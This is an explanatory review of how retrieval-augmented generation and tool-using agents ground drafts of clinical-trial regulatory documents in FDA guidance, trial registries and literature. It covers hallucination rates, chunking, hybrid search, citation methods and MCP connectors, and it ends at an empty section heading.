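# Retrieval-augmented generation for regulated documents: how models are grounded in guidance, trial registries and literature, and what it changes

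## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and why use it for regulated documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for making a language model use retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training. The system searches a collection of sources for passages that seem relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. The model then uses those passages to write its response and can cite them. The method appeals to people who write regulated documents, because their text must follow current rules and a reviewer may check any reference. A law, a regulator or an ethics board sets the content or form of these documents. Clinical trials produce many of them, from the trial plan to the application for drug approval.

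### What a model remembers and what it makes up

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (2026) that a model on its own cannot check a claim against the world. What it states about a drug or a rule comes from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and training stops on a date called the knowledge cutoff.

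Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training cutoffs of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the specification page for a model released on September 1, 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic lists the same month for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. A gap of two or three months between cutoff and release hardly matters for most uses, but people keep using a model long after its release. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its knowledge will be some fifteen months old. If a regulator changes a rule in the meantime, the model may well give the old rule in confident prose.

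Models also invent things, which is called hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace this to two causes, one of which lies in the initial training. Writing only valid sentences is harder than telling valid sentences from invalid ones, and they prove that a freshly trained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify sentences as valid or not. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but a fact like a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. For such facts, the error rate should be no lower than the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors. Protocols and registry entries are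 full of one-off facts, such as a registration number or the week in which a trial measured a secondary outcome.

The other cause is how models are scored. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors.

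References are easy to invent because their form is so regular. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and reported the results in the preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. All three gave a plausible but wrong title and the wrong year. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early baseline study by Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to nonexistent titles.

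Those models are outdated, and newer ones recall more, but their recall is still far from complete. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge across several professional fields, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68% of the questions correctly. Models also differ widely in how often they make up an answer when they lack the correct one. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with "NA" as a permitted answer. Overall, 33.6% of the replies classified a nonexistent species, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. This supports the argument in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

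A reader cannot rely on the draft's wording to tell when it may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 142 factual questions. They found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

### The documents, and what an error costs

Five kinds of document account for most of the writing around a clinical trial. The sponsor in the table is the company, university or other body responsible for the trial.

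| Document | Content | Writers | Reviewers | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol | Who may enter, what they receive, what the staff measure, how the statisticians analyze it | Sponsor's physicians, statisticians and medical writers | Regulator and ethics board | Harm to participants from a wrong dose or entry criterion; a formal amendment and a new round of review |
| Consent form | Purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives, in plain language | Sponsor, then each trial site | Ethics board | People join without knowing of a risk; staff may have to ask for consent again |
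| Clinical study report | Full methods and results of a finished trial | Sponsor's medical writers and statisticians | Regulator | A wrong picture of benefit or harm behind an approval decision |
| Registry entry | Design, status and later results, in set fields | Sponsor or lead investigator | Registry staff, who check form more than science | Patients and doctors misread who can join; late or missing results can bring fines in the US |
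| Submission | The whole package of reports, data and summaries for approval | Sponsor's regulatory staff | Regulator | Questions, delay or refusal |

These documents share much of their content. The entry criteria in the protocol reappear in the registry entry, the consent form and the study report, so one wrong number in the protocol can end up in all of them. Errors can spread further once results are public. Sharpton and colleagues warn that errors in biomedical research can pass through systematic reviews and clinical guidelines into patient care.

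### Guidance, registries and literature

The people who write these documents draw on sources of very different standing.

Guidance documents are a regulator's published statements of its current thinking on how to meet a requirement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published over 2,700 of them. FDA guidance generally isn't legally binding, so a sponsor may choose another approach that satisfies the law, but should expect to explain why. In guidance, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" marks a legal requirement, so a paraphrase that swaps them misstates what is required. Guidance is written as long prose, in draft and final versions, and can go unchanged for years before being substantially revised. ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice, was revised in 2016 and then stayed the same until January 2025, when a thorough rewrite replaced it.

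A trial registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov holds one record per trial, with set fields for details such as the condition, treatments, outcomes and number of participants. Software can filter records exactly by these fields, which it cannot do with prose. A record is good evidence of what a sponsor planned and reported, but it does not determine what another sponsor should do. Precedent can mislead because many registered trials have weak designs. Sponsors can also revise a record at any time while a trial runs.

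Research literature grows every day. A paper has no regulatory force, and its weight depends on its methods, whether other studies agree and whether the journal has retracted it. Many papers are behind paywalls, so a system may have only the abstract, which often omits the exceptions and subgroups that matter to a protocol.

A search that ranks passages only by how similar they are to the question ignores all of this. A draft guidance, the final version that replaced it and a journal commentary on either can contain nearly the same sentence.

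### The idea of RAG and where it came from

In a RAG system, software cuts the source documents into short stretches of text called chunks and indexes them; when a request arrives, it retrieves the chunks that match best and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from the request and the chunks together. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, call these stages indexing, retrieval and generation. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who worked at Facebook AI Research and two universities. They joined BART, a model with 400 million parameters and tiny by present standards, to a copy of Wikipedia in 21 million chunks of 100 words. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a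 question *x* is a weighted sum over the best-matching chunks *z*:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor measures how well the chunk matches the question, and the second measures how likely the answer is given the question and the chunk. Lewis and colleagues trained the two parts together. Systems like those Yang and colleagues describe skip this joint training and put the retrieved chunks into the input of a ready-made model.

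One of the 2020 experiments explains much of the later interest from regulated fields. Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the system who held 82 leadership posts that had changed hands between those dates. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with the matching index, but only 12% and 4% with the wrong one. Swapping the index updated the answers without any retraining, but a superseded guideline left in the index will produce superseded text just as reliably.

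The model also still drew on its memory when it had retrieval. On one set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved chunk contained the answer. This helps accuracy but can be a problem in a protocol, where a reviewer wants to know that a dose came from the cited source. Yang and colleagues similarly complain that, in medical systems, it is hard to tell which part of an answer came from which passage without manual inspection.

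### Why not retrain the model, or paste in the whole document?

Retraining a model on new guidance, usually through a shorter round of training called fine-tuning, puts the new text into the model's parameters. This takes computing time whenever the rules change, and there is still no source passage to cite. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. With RAG, a team can delete a withdrawn guidance document from the index, and the next draft will no longer draw on it unless the model has retained the old text from training.

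Pasting the whole document into the input is a more practical alternative to retrieval than it was a few years ago. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 accepts up to one million tokens, about 555,000 words, which is enough for a protocol and a stack of guidance documents. An input of that size costs $10 at list price, and rereading the same stored text costs 25 cents. For a question about one known document, pasting it in is often the sensible choice because there is no search step that could miss the relevant paragraph.

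Putting full documents in the model's input works less well when nobody knows in advance which document holds the answer. If the FDA's 2,700 guidance documents averaged only 5,000 words, they would fill that input about 24 times over. Sharpton and colleagues also note that models attend unevenly across long inputs, so they may not use all the text that fits. The two methods are easy to combine by using search to choose a few documents and then putting their full text in the input.

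*Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 studies. In an early one that used multiple-choice medical questions, retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73.4% to 80.0% and the weaker GPT-3.5's from 60.7% to 71.6%. These gains are useful, but the models are old, and answering exam questions is very different from drafting a consent form. Retrieval also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because, as Kalai and colleagues observe, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. Sharpton and colleagues describe tools such as search as "relocating the verification problem rather than dissolving it". This seems right, because a person who once had to check whether a source existed now has to check whether the model read it correctly.

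### Three outcomes to measure

Whether RAG improves a regulated document depends on what one measures, and three outcomes matter most.

Factual currency means that the text matches the version of the guidance or evidence now in force. Testing this requires a date and a known change, as in the experiment with the world leaders.

A draft has higher writing quality if it contains every required element, suits its readers and needs less correction by an expert. A consent form can be fully up to date and still be too hard for a patient to read.

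Citation fidelity involves three separate tests: whether the cited source exists, whether it is relevant to the statement, and whether it supports the statement. Even systems with web access can fail the first test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that systems with retrieval fabricate 3–13% of the web addresses they cite.

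Suppose a draft protocol states that patients over 75 need no dose reduction for a certain drug, and cites a trial. A database search confirms that the trial exists, and it is relevant because it studied doses of the same drug in the same disease. But it enrolled only people aged 40 to 70, so it doesn't support the claim, and anyone who checks only the title will miss this.

Studies often combine several of these failures into one "hallucination rate", which makes their numbers hard to compare. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the definitions of hallucination differed. Amugongo and colleagues also found no standard way of evaluating RAG in healthcare.

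### Model judges

Checking whether a source supports a statement means reading the two side by side, which is slow and expensive for thousands of references. Many studies therefore use a model judge, a language model that follows a set of instructions to grade the statement against the source. The judge can make the same sort of mistake as the model under test. Kalai and colleagues note that a model grader may occasionally score a wrong bluff as correct. Sharpton and colleagues point to evidence that models favor their own output, which is a good reason not to let a model grade itself.

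So a result from a model judge means little until the study reports how often the judge agreed with human graders on the same items. Raw agreement can flatter. If 90% of references support their statements, a judge that approves everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time and catches no errors at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance:

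κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that approves everything scores 0.

Two raters can have a high kappa and still make the same mistakes. In a study by Sadi and colleagues, two human raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored for correctness, with a kappa of 0.853. An audit then found that both had marked 19 of those answers "incorrect" when the replies had only asked for missing information and should have been labelled "abstained" under the study's rules. Across the full data, the researchers had to change 247 labels. A model judge and a human grader can also make the same mistakes if they work from the same loose instructions, so a study should publish its definition of each grade, with examples, alongside the agreement figure.

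## How does a retrieval system find passages and turn them into cited text?

Before software can index a document, it has to extract the text, split it into chunks and turn each chunk into numbers that a search can compare. After the search, many systems reorder the best matches, and either the model or separate software attaches the references to the answer. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) covered 128 highly cited studies and used the 2020 design by Lewis and colleagues as its baseline. Researchers have since added keyword search, repeated rounds of retrieval and graphs of linked facts to that design. An early mistake can carry through every later step, often with no sign in the finished text.

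### Extracting text from PDFs

Guidance and protocols mostly circulate as PDFs. A PDF records which characters to draw and where on the page, but often not which of them form a row, a column or a sentence. Systems usually use a parser that reads the characters directly and infers their order from their positions. Scanned pages are images, so they need optical character recognition (OCR) to convert them to text. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes a system for compliance staff at the drug company Roche. Direct extraction alone would have left almost a third of the PDFs out of the index, because it failed for 140 of 454. OCR cut the failures to five.

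Extraction can ruin a table because a cell means nothing without its row and column headings. If the parser reads straight across the page, a dosing schedule can become a string of numbers, and a table that continues onto the next page loses its headings. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, tested ten extraction systems on 570 difficult documents from 12 industries. Hunyuan-OCR, a specialized model, scored 86% on text but only 53% on tables, though it had scored 92% on tables in a standard benchmark. Newer systems do better but still make mistakes. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (November 2026) reports a score of 0.84 out of 1 for OCRia-1 on a tables-only benchmark, against 0.82 for the next best system.

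Some extraction errors are hard to spot because the result looks normal. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) describes a shipping document in which GLM-OCR changed the total from $426,370 to $420,370. The amount in words was still correct, so a careful reader could have caught the error, but few dose tables spell out their numbers.

Formatting can matter as much as the characters. Sun and colleagues show a contract in which a 90-day deadline was struck out and replaced with 60 days. The extracted text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the answer from the model that received it attributed the wording to drafting errors in the contract. Across documents where color, underlining or strikethrough carried meaning, the extraction systems averaged 83% accuracy, but the answers based on their output averaged only 53%. Amended protocols with marked changes also use formatting to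 convey meaning.

When Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 answer from images of the retrieved pages instead of extracted text, average accuracy fell from 74% to 53%. GPT-5 is now an old model, and its successors may do better.

### Cutting the text into chunks

*Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common toolkits for building these systems, split documents into fixed-length chunks by default. The splits can fall anywhere, even between a rule and its exception. For example, one chunk might end with "Participants may continue the study drug" and the next begin with "unless liver enzymes exceed three times the upper limit of normal". If the search finds only the first chunk, the model's answer will leave out the exception.

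Developers try to avoid this by repeating the end of one chunk at the start of the next, or by cutting at sentence, paragraph or section breaks. They can also search small chunks but give the model the larger section around each match. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, compared 36 methods in six fields. Overlapping pairs of paragraphs did best overall and in law, while chunks of flexible length did best in health. With paragraph pairs, the top result was relevant for about 24% of questions, against 2–3% with fixed-length cuts. But those fixed-length chunks were only 100 characters long, about one sentence, so much of the gap may come from their size rather than where the cuts fell.

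Chunk size made less difference in a compliance chatbot that Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues built for the German arm of the accounting firm PwC (*Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance*, 2025). On a scale of 0 to 5, its answers scored 3.61 with chunks of up to 256 tokens, 3.72 with 512 and 3.56 with 2,048. Overlap between chunks may not help much either. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that it enlarged the index without measurable benefit, but the test used general factual questions, which seldom depend on an exception in the following paragraph.

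### Embeddings and metadata

An embedding model turns each chunk, and later the question, into a list of several hundred or more numbers. The system compares the question's list *q* with a chunk's list *d* by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the arrows in space that the lists represent, so that only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. This lets a search for "kidney failure" find a passage on "renal impairment", but a sentence requiring a test and a sentence waiving it can also score almost the same, because both are about the test.

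Most teams use a general-purpose embedding model, whose training data may include little hospital jargon and few hospital abbreviations. To address this, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, used 400,000 German documents from University Hospital Essen. They had a language model write questions about each chunk of text, which gave 11 million usable question–answer pairs. They then trained an open embedding model to place each question close to the chunk it came from. In a search test, mean average precision rose from 0.14 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant chunks near the top.

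The answers improved far less. Their similarity to reference answers, measured by BERTScore, rose from 0.756 to 0.769 when the system searched across patients, and from 0.778 to 0.781 when it searched only the right patient's records. Restricting the search to one patient seems to have helped more than fine-tuning. A model judge scored the ranking of the retrieved chunks at 0.69 for the original embedding model across patients, 0.78 after fine-tuning, and 0.87 for the original model within one patient's records. The comparison is rough because the question sets differed somewhat. Still, a team with a limited budget might do well to label its documents by product and trial before training an embedding model. The training data were also noisy. In 18% of the 200 pairs a physician checked, the chunk did not contain the answer.

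Labels like these are metadata, the stored facts about a chunk's source, typically its title, section, date, status and jurisdiction. They let the system filter exactly, for instance to US documents only or the version now in force. Filtering fails when a label is wrong or missing. If someone has marked a final guidance as a draft, a filter for final documents will exclude it, however well its text matches the question.

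### Keyword search and fusion

Keyword search complements embeddings because it rewards exact matches, which matter for drug codes, section numbers and abbreviations. The usual scoring method is BM25:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L))

The sum runs over the words *t* in the question, and *f* is the number of times each one occurs in the chunk. IDF(t) is a weight that grows as a word gets rarer: with *N* chunks in the index and *n* containing the word, it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). The rest of the formula makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before, and keeps long chunks from scoring higher just because they contain more words. |d| is the chunk's length, *L* is the average length, and k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. BM25 matches words, not meanings, so a question about "kidney failure" won't match "renal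 impairment".

Hybrid retrieval runs both searches. Their scores are on different scales, so many systems combine the rankings instead, by reciprocal rank fusion (RRF):

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

The sum runs over the two rankings. The customary constant of 60 keeps a single first place from outweighing everything else.

In an invented example, a user asks, "When must a sponsor report a fatal SUSAR?" A SUSAR is a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction. The index holds 10,000 chunks, of which 4,000 contain "sponsor", 2,500 "report", 200 "fatal" and only 20 "SUSAR". The search ignores words like "when" and "must", and the formula gives the other four weights of 0.92, 1.39, 3.91 and 6.19. If every chunk is of average length and contains each matching word only once, its BM25 score is the sum of those words' weights.

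| Chunk | Content | Cosine similarity (rank) | BM25 (rank) | RRF (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The sponsor must promptly notify the regulator of deaths in the trial | 0.86 (1) | 0.92 (4) | 0.03202 (3) |
| B | The sponsor must report serious adverse events in a yearly summary | 0.81 (2) | 2.30 (2) | 0.03226 (2) |
| C | Fatal or life-threatening SUSAR: 7 days | 0.74 (3) | 10.10 (1) | 0.03227 (1) |
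| D | The investigator must report protocol deviations to the ethics board | 0.52 (4) | 1.39 (3) | 0.03150 (4) |

Only C contains the deadline. Embedding search ranks it third because it is a terse line built around an abbreviation that was rare in the embedding model's training data, while A and B are much more similar to the question. If the system passes two chunks to the model, embedding search alone selects A and B, which leaves out the deadline. Fusion selects C and B. The margin is tiny because RRF uses only C's rank in the keyword search, not the size of its lead.

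Two measures describe this difference. Precision at *k* is the number of relevant chunks among the first *k*, divided by *k*. Coverage at *k* is the share of the needed facts that appear in at least one of the first *k* chunks. Here the question needs one fact, so fusion raises coverage at 2 from 0 to 1. Precision at 2 is one half after fusion, because B is not relevant. Precision can also be perfect when coverage is incomplete. If a question about enrolling children needs the rules on both the parents' permission and the child's assent, five chunks about the parents' permission alone give a precision at 5 of 1 but a coverage at 5 of one half.

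Gains from hybrid search can be modest. In the PwC tests, the chatbot's answers scored 3.76 with hybrid search, 3.72 with embeddings alone and 3.60 with keywords alone. Hillebrand and colleagues describe hybrid search as consistently better, but its lead over embeddings alone was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. GPT-4o gave the scores, which had a correlation of 0.70 with experts' scores. The 124 test questions came from PwC's own specialists, and perhaps few of them depended on a rare term.

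### Reranking and the prompt

The embedding model processes the question and each chunk separately, so it cannot check whether a condition in one matches a condition in the other. A reranker can do this, usually with a cross-encoder, which processes the question and one chunk together and gives the pair a relevance score. In the SUSAR example, a good reranker should put C well ahead of B. Scoring every chunk in the index this way would be too slow, so systems rerank only the best matches from the search. In RegGuard, the typical response time rose from 110 milliseconds for three candidates to 421 for fifteen. A reranker cannot recover a chunk that the search missed, and it can push a needed chunk below the cutoff.

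The system then assembles the prompt, the full input to the model. It typically contains instructions, the question and the top five to twenty chunks, each with an identifier. In their published prompt, Hillebrand and colleagues instruct the model to give a file name and chunk number after every fact, to list each source separately, and to state when the context does not contain the answer. It is easy to leave out the document title or section heading, but a chunk that gives a limit of 15 days is useless if the model cannot tell what the limit applies to.

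The number of chunks is a compromise, because too few may omit an exception and too many may bury the relevant chunk. The PwC chatbot scored 3.72 with five chunks, 3.76 with ten and 3.72 with twenty, so the number hardly mattered. Bennani saw quality decline beyond about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text, but with a small model of 8 billion parameters. That threshold is unlikely to apply to current models, which take in several hundred times as much text.

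Developers usually use a general-purpose model to write the answer and turn its randomness down so that the same question gives nearly the same answer each time. Even with the right chunks, the model can drop a condition, merge two rules or fill a gap from its training data.

### Three ways to attach references

The model can cite as it writes, in a single pass, by placing a chunk's identifier after each statement. *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that this method depends on how well the model follows the required format. Software can easily check that an identifier belongs to a chunk in the prompt, but not that the chunk supports the sentence.

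The alternative is to write first and add references afterwards. The system searches for a passage that supports each statement in the draft, or analyzes the model's internal signals to trace where the statement came from. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of the methods that use outside evidence retrieve it before writing and 18% afterwards. The drawback of adding references later for regulated documents is that the model may have written a sentence from memory, so the cited passage agrees with the sentence but had no influence on it. When no passage agrees, a poorly designed system may attach the closest one.

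*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, almost always with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Two library staff checked samples of the output. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with references added afterwards and 69% of those with references written during generation. They also found citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of cases respectively. These last two rates are high partly because the model is weak and partly because genuine sources outside the collection counted as hallucinations.

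The averages obscure a trade-off between correctness and coverage of the expected sources. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but cited only 27% of those sources, while adding references afterwards scored 75% and cited 74%. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding references afterwards for high-stakes work. Their data also suggest that the choice of method matters less than whether the system uses retrieval, which raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% for the model that cited while writing.

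In the third method, the system returns the exact source span. Software numbers the sentences or characters of each document, the model selects the ones it relies on, and code copies the original words next to the statement. The model cannot misquote the passage because it doesn't retype it, and a reviewer can quickly compare the two texts. These advantages make this method the most attractive choice for a protocol. But the span can omit an exception two lines later. The span is also copied from the extracted text, so if OCR has changed a dose, the system will quote the wrong dose. A link to the original page is a sensible precaution.

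### Systems built for regulation

Kim and Min (2024) describe QA-RAG, an early design for drug regulation, in *From RAG to QA-RAG*. They fine-tuned a model to draft an answer, then searched with both the question and the draft, taking half of the documents from each search. The draft is likely to share more vocabulary with the guidelines than the question does. In the conference version, Kim, Hur and Min (2025) report better precision and recall than conventional retrieval. But the draft is based on what the model learned in training, so a superseded rule in the draft may lead the search to a superseded document.

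*Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2025) addressed the narrower problem of deciding which technical standards apply to a medical device in China and the US. Its system stores each standard with its scope, limitations, status and region. It uses embeddings, keyword matching with a list of synonyms, and a reranker to find five candidates. A GPT model then labels each one "mandatory", "recommended" or "not applicable" and gives a reason. Afterwards, code restores the region, name and clause from the stored record, so the model cannot garble them.

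Experts had labeled the standards for 105 real devices. The system gave the right label 71% of the time, compared with 31% for retrieval without a language model and 14% for GPT-3.5 without retrieval. For 87% of the devices, the top five candidates included at least one applicable standard. Han and colleagues call this recall, but it is a much weaker result than finding 87% of the applicable standards, since a device may need several and the system gets full credit for finding one. The paper gives the size of the collection as 3,900 entries in one place and 300 in another, and finding a standard among 300 is much easier.

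Their prompt also uses a questionable shortcut by treating "shall" as a sign that a standard is mandatory. Voluntary standards also use "shall" for what a manufacturer must do to conform, and the FDA generally lets manufacturers choose whether to use the standards it recognizes. Whether a standard is binding depends on the law that refers to it, which the standard's own text may not mention.

Agarwal, Jomraj and colleagues (2025), in *RAGulating Compliance*, built a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from US federal regulations. One agent splits the regulations into sections. Another uses a language model to extract facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "FDA requires submission within 15 days". Other agents merge duplicates and store each fact with a link to the sections it came from. The system then retrieves the facts closest to a question and gives them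 to the model with their source sections. This can connect rules that are far apart in the text, such as several sections with the same 15-day deadline for appeals.

The measured benefit was very small. Answers scored 4.73 out of 5 with the graph and 4.71 without it, on questions that a language model had written. The team also measured what share of the retrieved sections matched the correct ones, at three levels of strictness. Retrieval with the graph did worse at the two looser levels and better only at the strictest, where it scored 29% against 17%. These figures are hard to interpret because the score without the graph rose from 8% at the loosest level to 27% at the middle one, and a stricter test cannot raise the share that matches for a fixed set of retrieved sections. The graph may still be worth having for audits, because every fact can be traced to its source. But the extraction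 step can also introduce errors, since a three-part fact has little room for conditions such as "unless".

RegGuard, the Roche system, uses ordinary text and improves the chunking and reranking. Its chunking method joins neighboring sentences when their cosine similarity passes a threshold. It then compares each group with the next few and merges similar ones, even if other text lies between them. This is meant to bring together passages such as a definition and its clarification in an appendix. A chunk merged from two places needs a reference to both, which makes exact citation harder. For reranking, Yang, Bian and Tang trained an open cross-encoder on about 4,300 question-passage pairs from Roche's documents.

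With fifteen retrieved passages, the full system found the right file for 80% of the test questions, compared with 60% for standard chunking and no reranker. The retrieved passages supported 93% of the statements in its answers, up from 85%. Running it costs about $200 a month. The size of the retrieval gain is doubtful, however, because the standard method did worse as it retrieved more passages, falling from 69% with three to 60% with fifteen. A file among the first three results should also be among the first fifteen, and the paper does not explain the drop. With three passages, the full system led by only seven percentage points.

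GPT-4 wrote the 967 test questions from Roche's documents. Two compliance officers reviewed a sample and rated the answers 3.87 out of 5 and the supporting evidence 4.25, but rated the questions only 2.89 for relevance to real compliance work. A question that a model writes from a passage tends to share the passage's wording, so the system can find the passage more easily than it could from a question asked by a colleague who doesn't know what the rule is called.

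## How do tool-using agents search guidance, registries and literature?

Most of the systems described so far search once and write from the results. This fails if the question uses the wrong term, or if the retrieved passage refers to another document for the answer. An agent can search again because it is a model that runs in a loop. It chooses what to look for, calls a tool such as a registry search, reads the result, and then either makes another call or writes the answer.

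The model writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and the values to search for. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. Developers call this alternation of reasoning and tool calls ReAct. Its main advantage is that a later query can use what an earlier one found, such as the official term for a condition. The drawbacks are that every extra call can fail, and that the model may make different calls when given the same question twice.

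Developers also have to tell the agent when to stop. *The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a system that looks for trials for radiation oncology patients. Its instructions set a target of about 7 to 15 trials. The model must search two to five times, moving to the next most relevant term each time. This works well for giving a doctor some options, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that "all comparable trials used this endpoint", because the search ends once it has found enough trials.

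### Why a registry needs a structured query

The passage search described in the previous section suits guidance, while a registry query can specify an exact value for each field. Google DeepMind gives an example in its instructions for models that search ClinicalTrials.gov: condition "cystic fibrosis", status "recruiting", phase 3, age group "child". Every record returned meets all four criteria. Embedding search can't guarantee this, because the record of a phase 2 trial in adults with cystic fibrosis may read almost the same.

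The model's task is to turn a request into these fields. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) has a model split a free-text question into condition, treatment and other terms, then joins them with "AND". Small differences in wording can determine whether a search finds anything. Zitnik Lab's *Clinicaltrials Gov Tools*, the documentation for a Harvard toolkit, warns that a search for "KEYNOTE-045", the name of a cancer trial, finds the right record, but adding "pembrolizumab urothelial carcinoma second-line platinum" returns nothing. The added words describe the trial correctly, but the search requires every one of them to appear in the record. The exact phrase "donor derived cell therapy" also matches no trials, while the same words match 251 when they don't have to appear as an exact phrase.

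When a search returns no results, an agent may report that no such trials exist, whereas a person would probably suspect the query. To prevent this, the Harvard tools return a count of the studies that a looser search would match.

*Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) reports the same trouble when its model searched for very specific diagnoses. The system now uses ordinary code to search for the precise diagnosis first and then for broader terms, which is more predictable than leaving the choice to the model. A copy of the registry's search documentation on Glama, a directory of connectors, marks some fields as searched with synonyms, so the paper's explanation that the registry doesn't recognize equivalent terms is too sweeping.

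A filter's results also depend on what sponsors entered. According to Zitnik Lab, 141,728 of the registry's 597,913 studies have no recorded phase. Many are presumably observational studies, which don't have phases, but an agent calculating the share of trials in phase 3 will get a different answer depending on whether it counts them. The Harvard search tool also has no date setting, so the agent has to write date limits in the registry's query language.

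### The Model Context Protocol

Each database has its own query format, so connecting five applications to five databases could take 25 separate pieces of software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives the databases a common interface.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines a host as the application that runs the model, and a client as the part of the host that connects to a server. The server provides access to a source such as a trial registry. It can offer tools for the model to call, data for it to read and ready-made prompts for users. The release notes for the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) show a sample call with the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and the search term "otters". A registry call has the same form, with a condition and a trial phase as the search terms. Developers now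 download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

Connectors for trial work have multiplied in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was connecting Claude to ClinicalTrials.gov, PubMed, the trial-data company Medidata and two servers for preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. Some database owners build their own connectors, as Open Targets (2026) did for its evidence on drug targets. Drug-discovery agents also use such connectors. *Mozi* (2026), for example, searches ClinicalTrials.gov for competing trials.

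Independent developers have built MCP servers for the FDA's public data. *openfda-mcp-server* (2026) covers adverse events, recalls, drug labels and approvals, and Glama's *Unofficial FDA MCP Server* adds patent data. *openfda-mcp-server* doesn't list guidance documents among its contents, so a team that wants an agent to search guidance may have to build its own index or rely on web search. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA is connecting its internal assistant, Elsa, to a system that combines 40 sources of application data.

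MCP standardizes the form of a request but doesn't ensure that the answer is complete. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a finding that 92% of MCP tools are bare wrappers around an existing programming interface (API), which software uses to query a database. It advises users to check which operations a third-party server offers, because the server may omit some that the API supports.

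### One request, from guidance to draft

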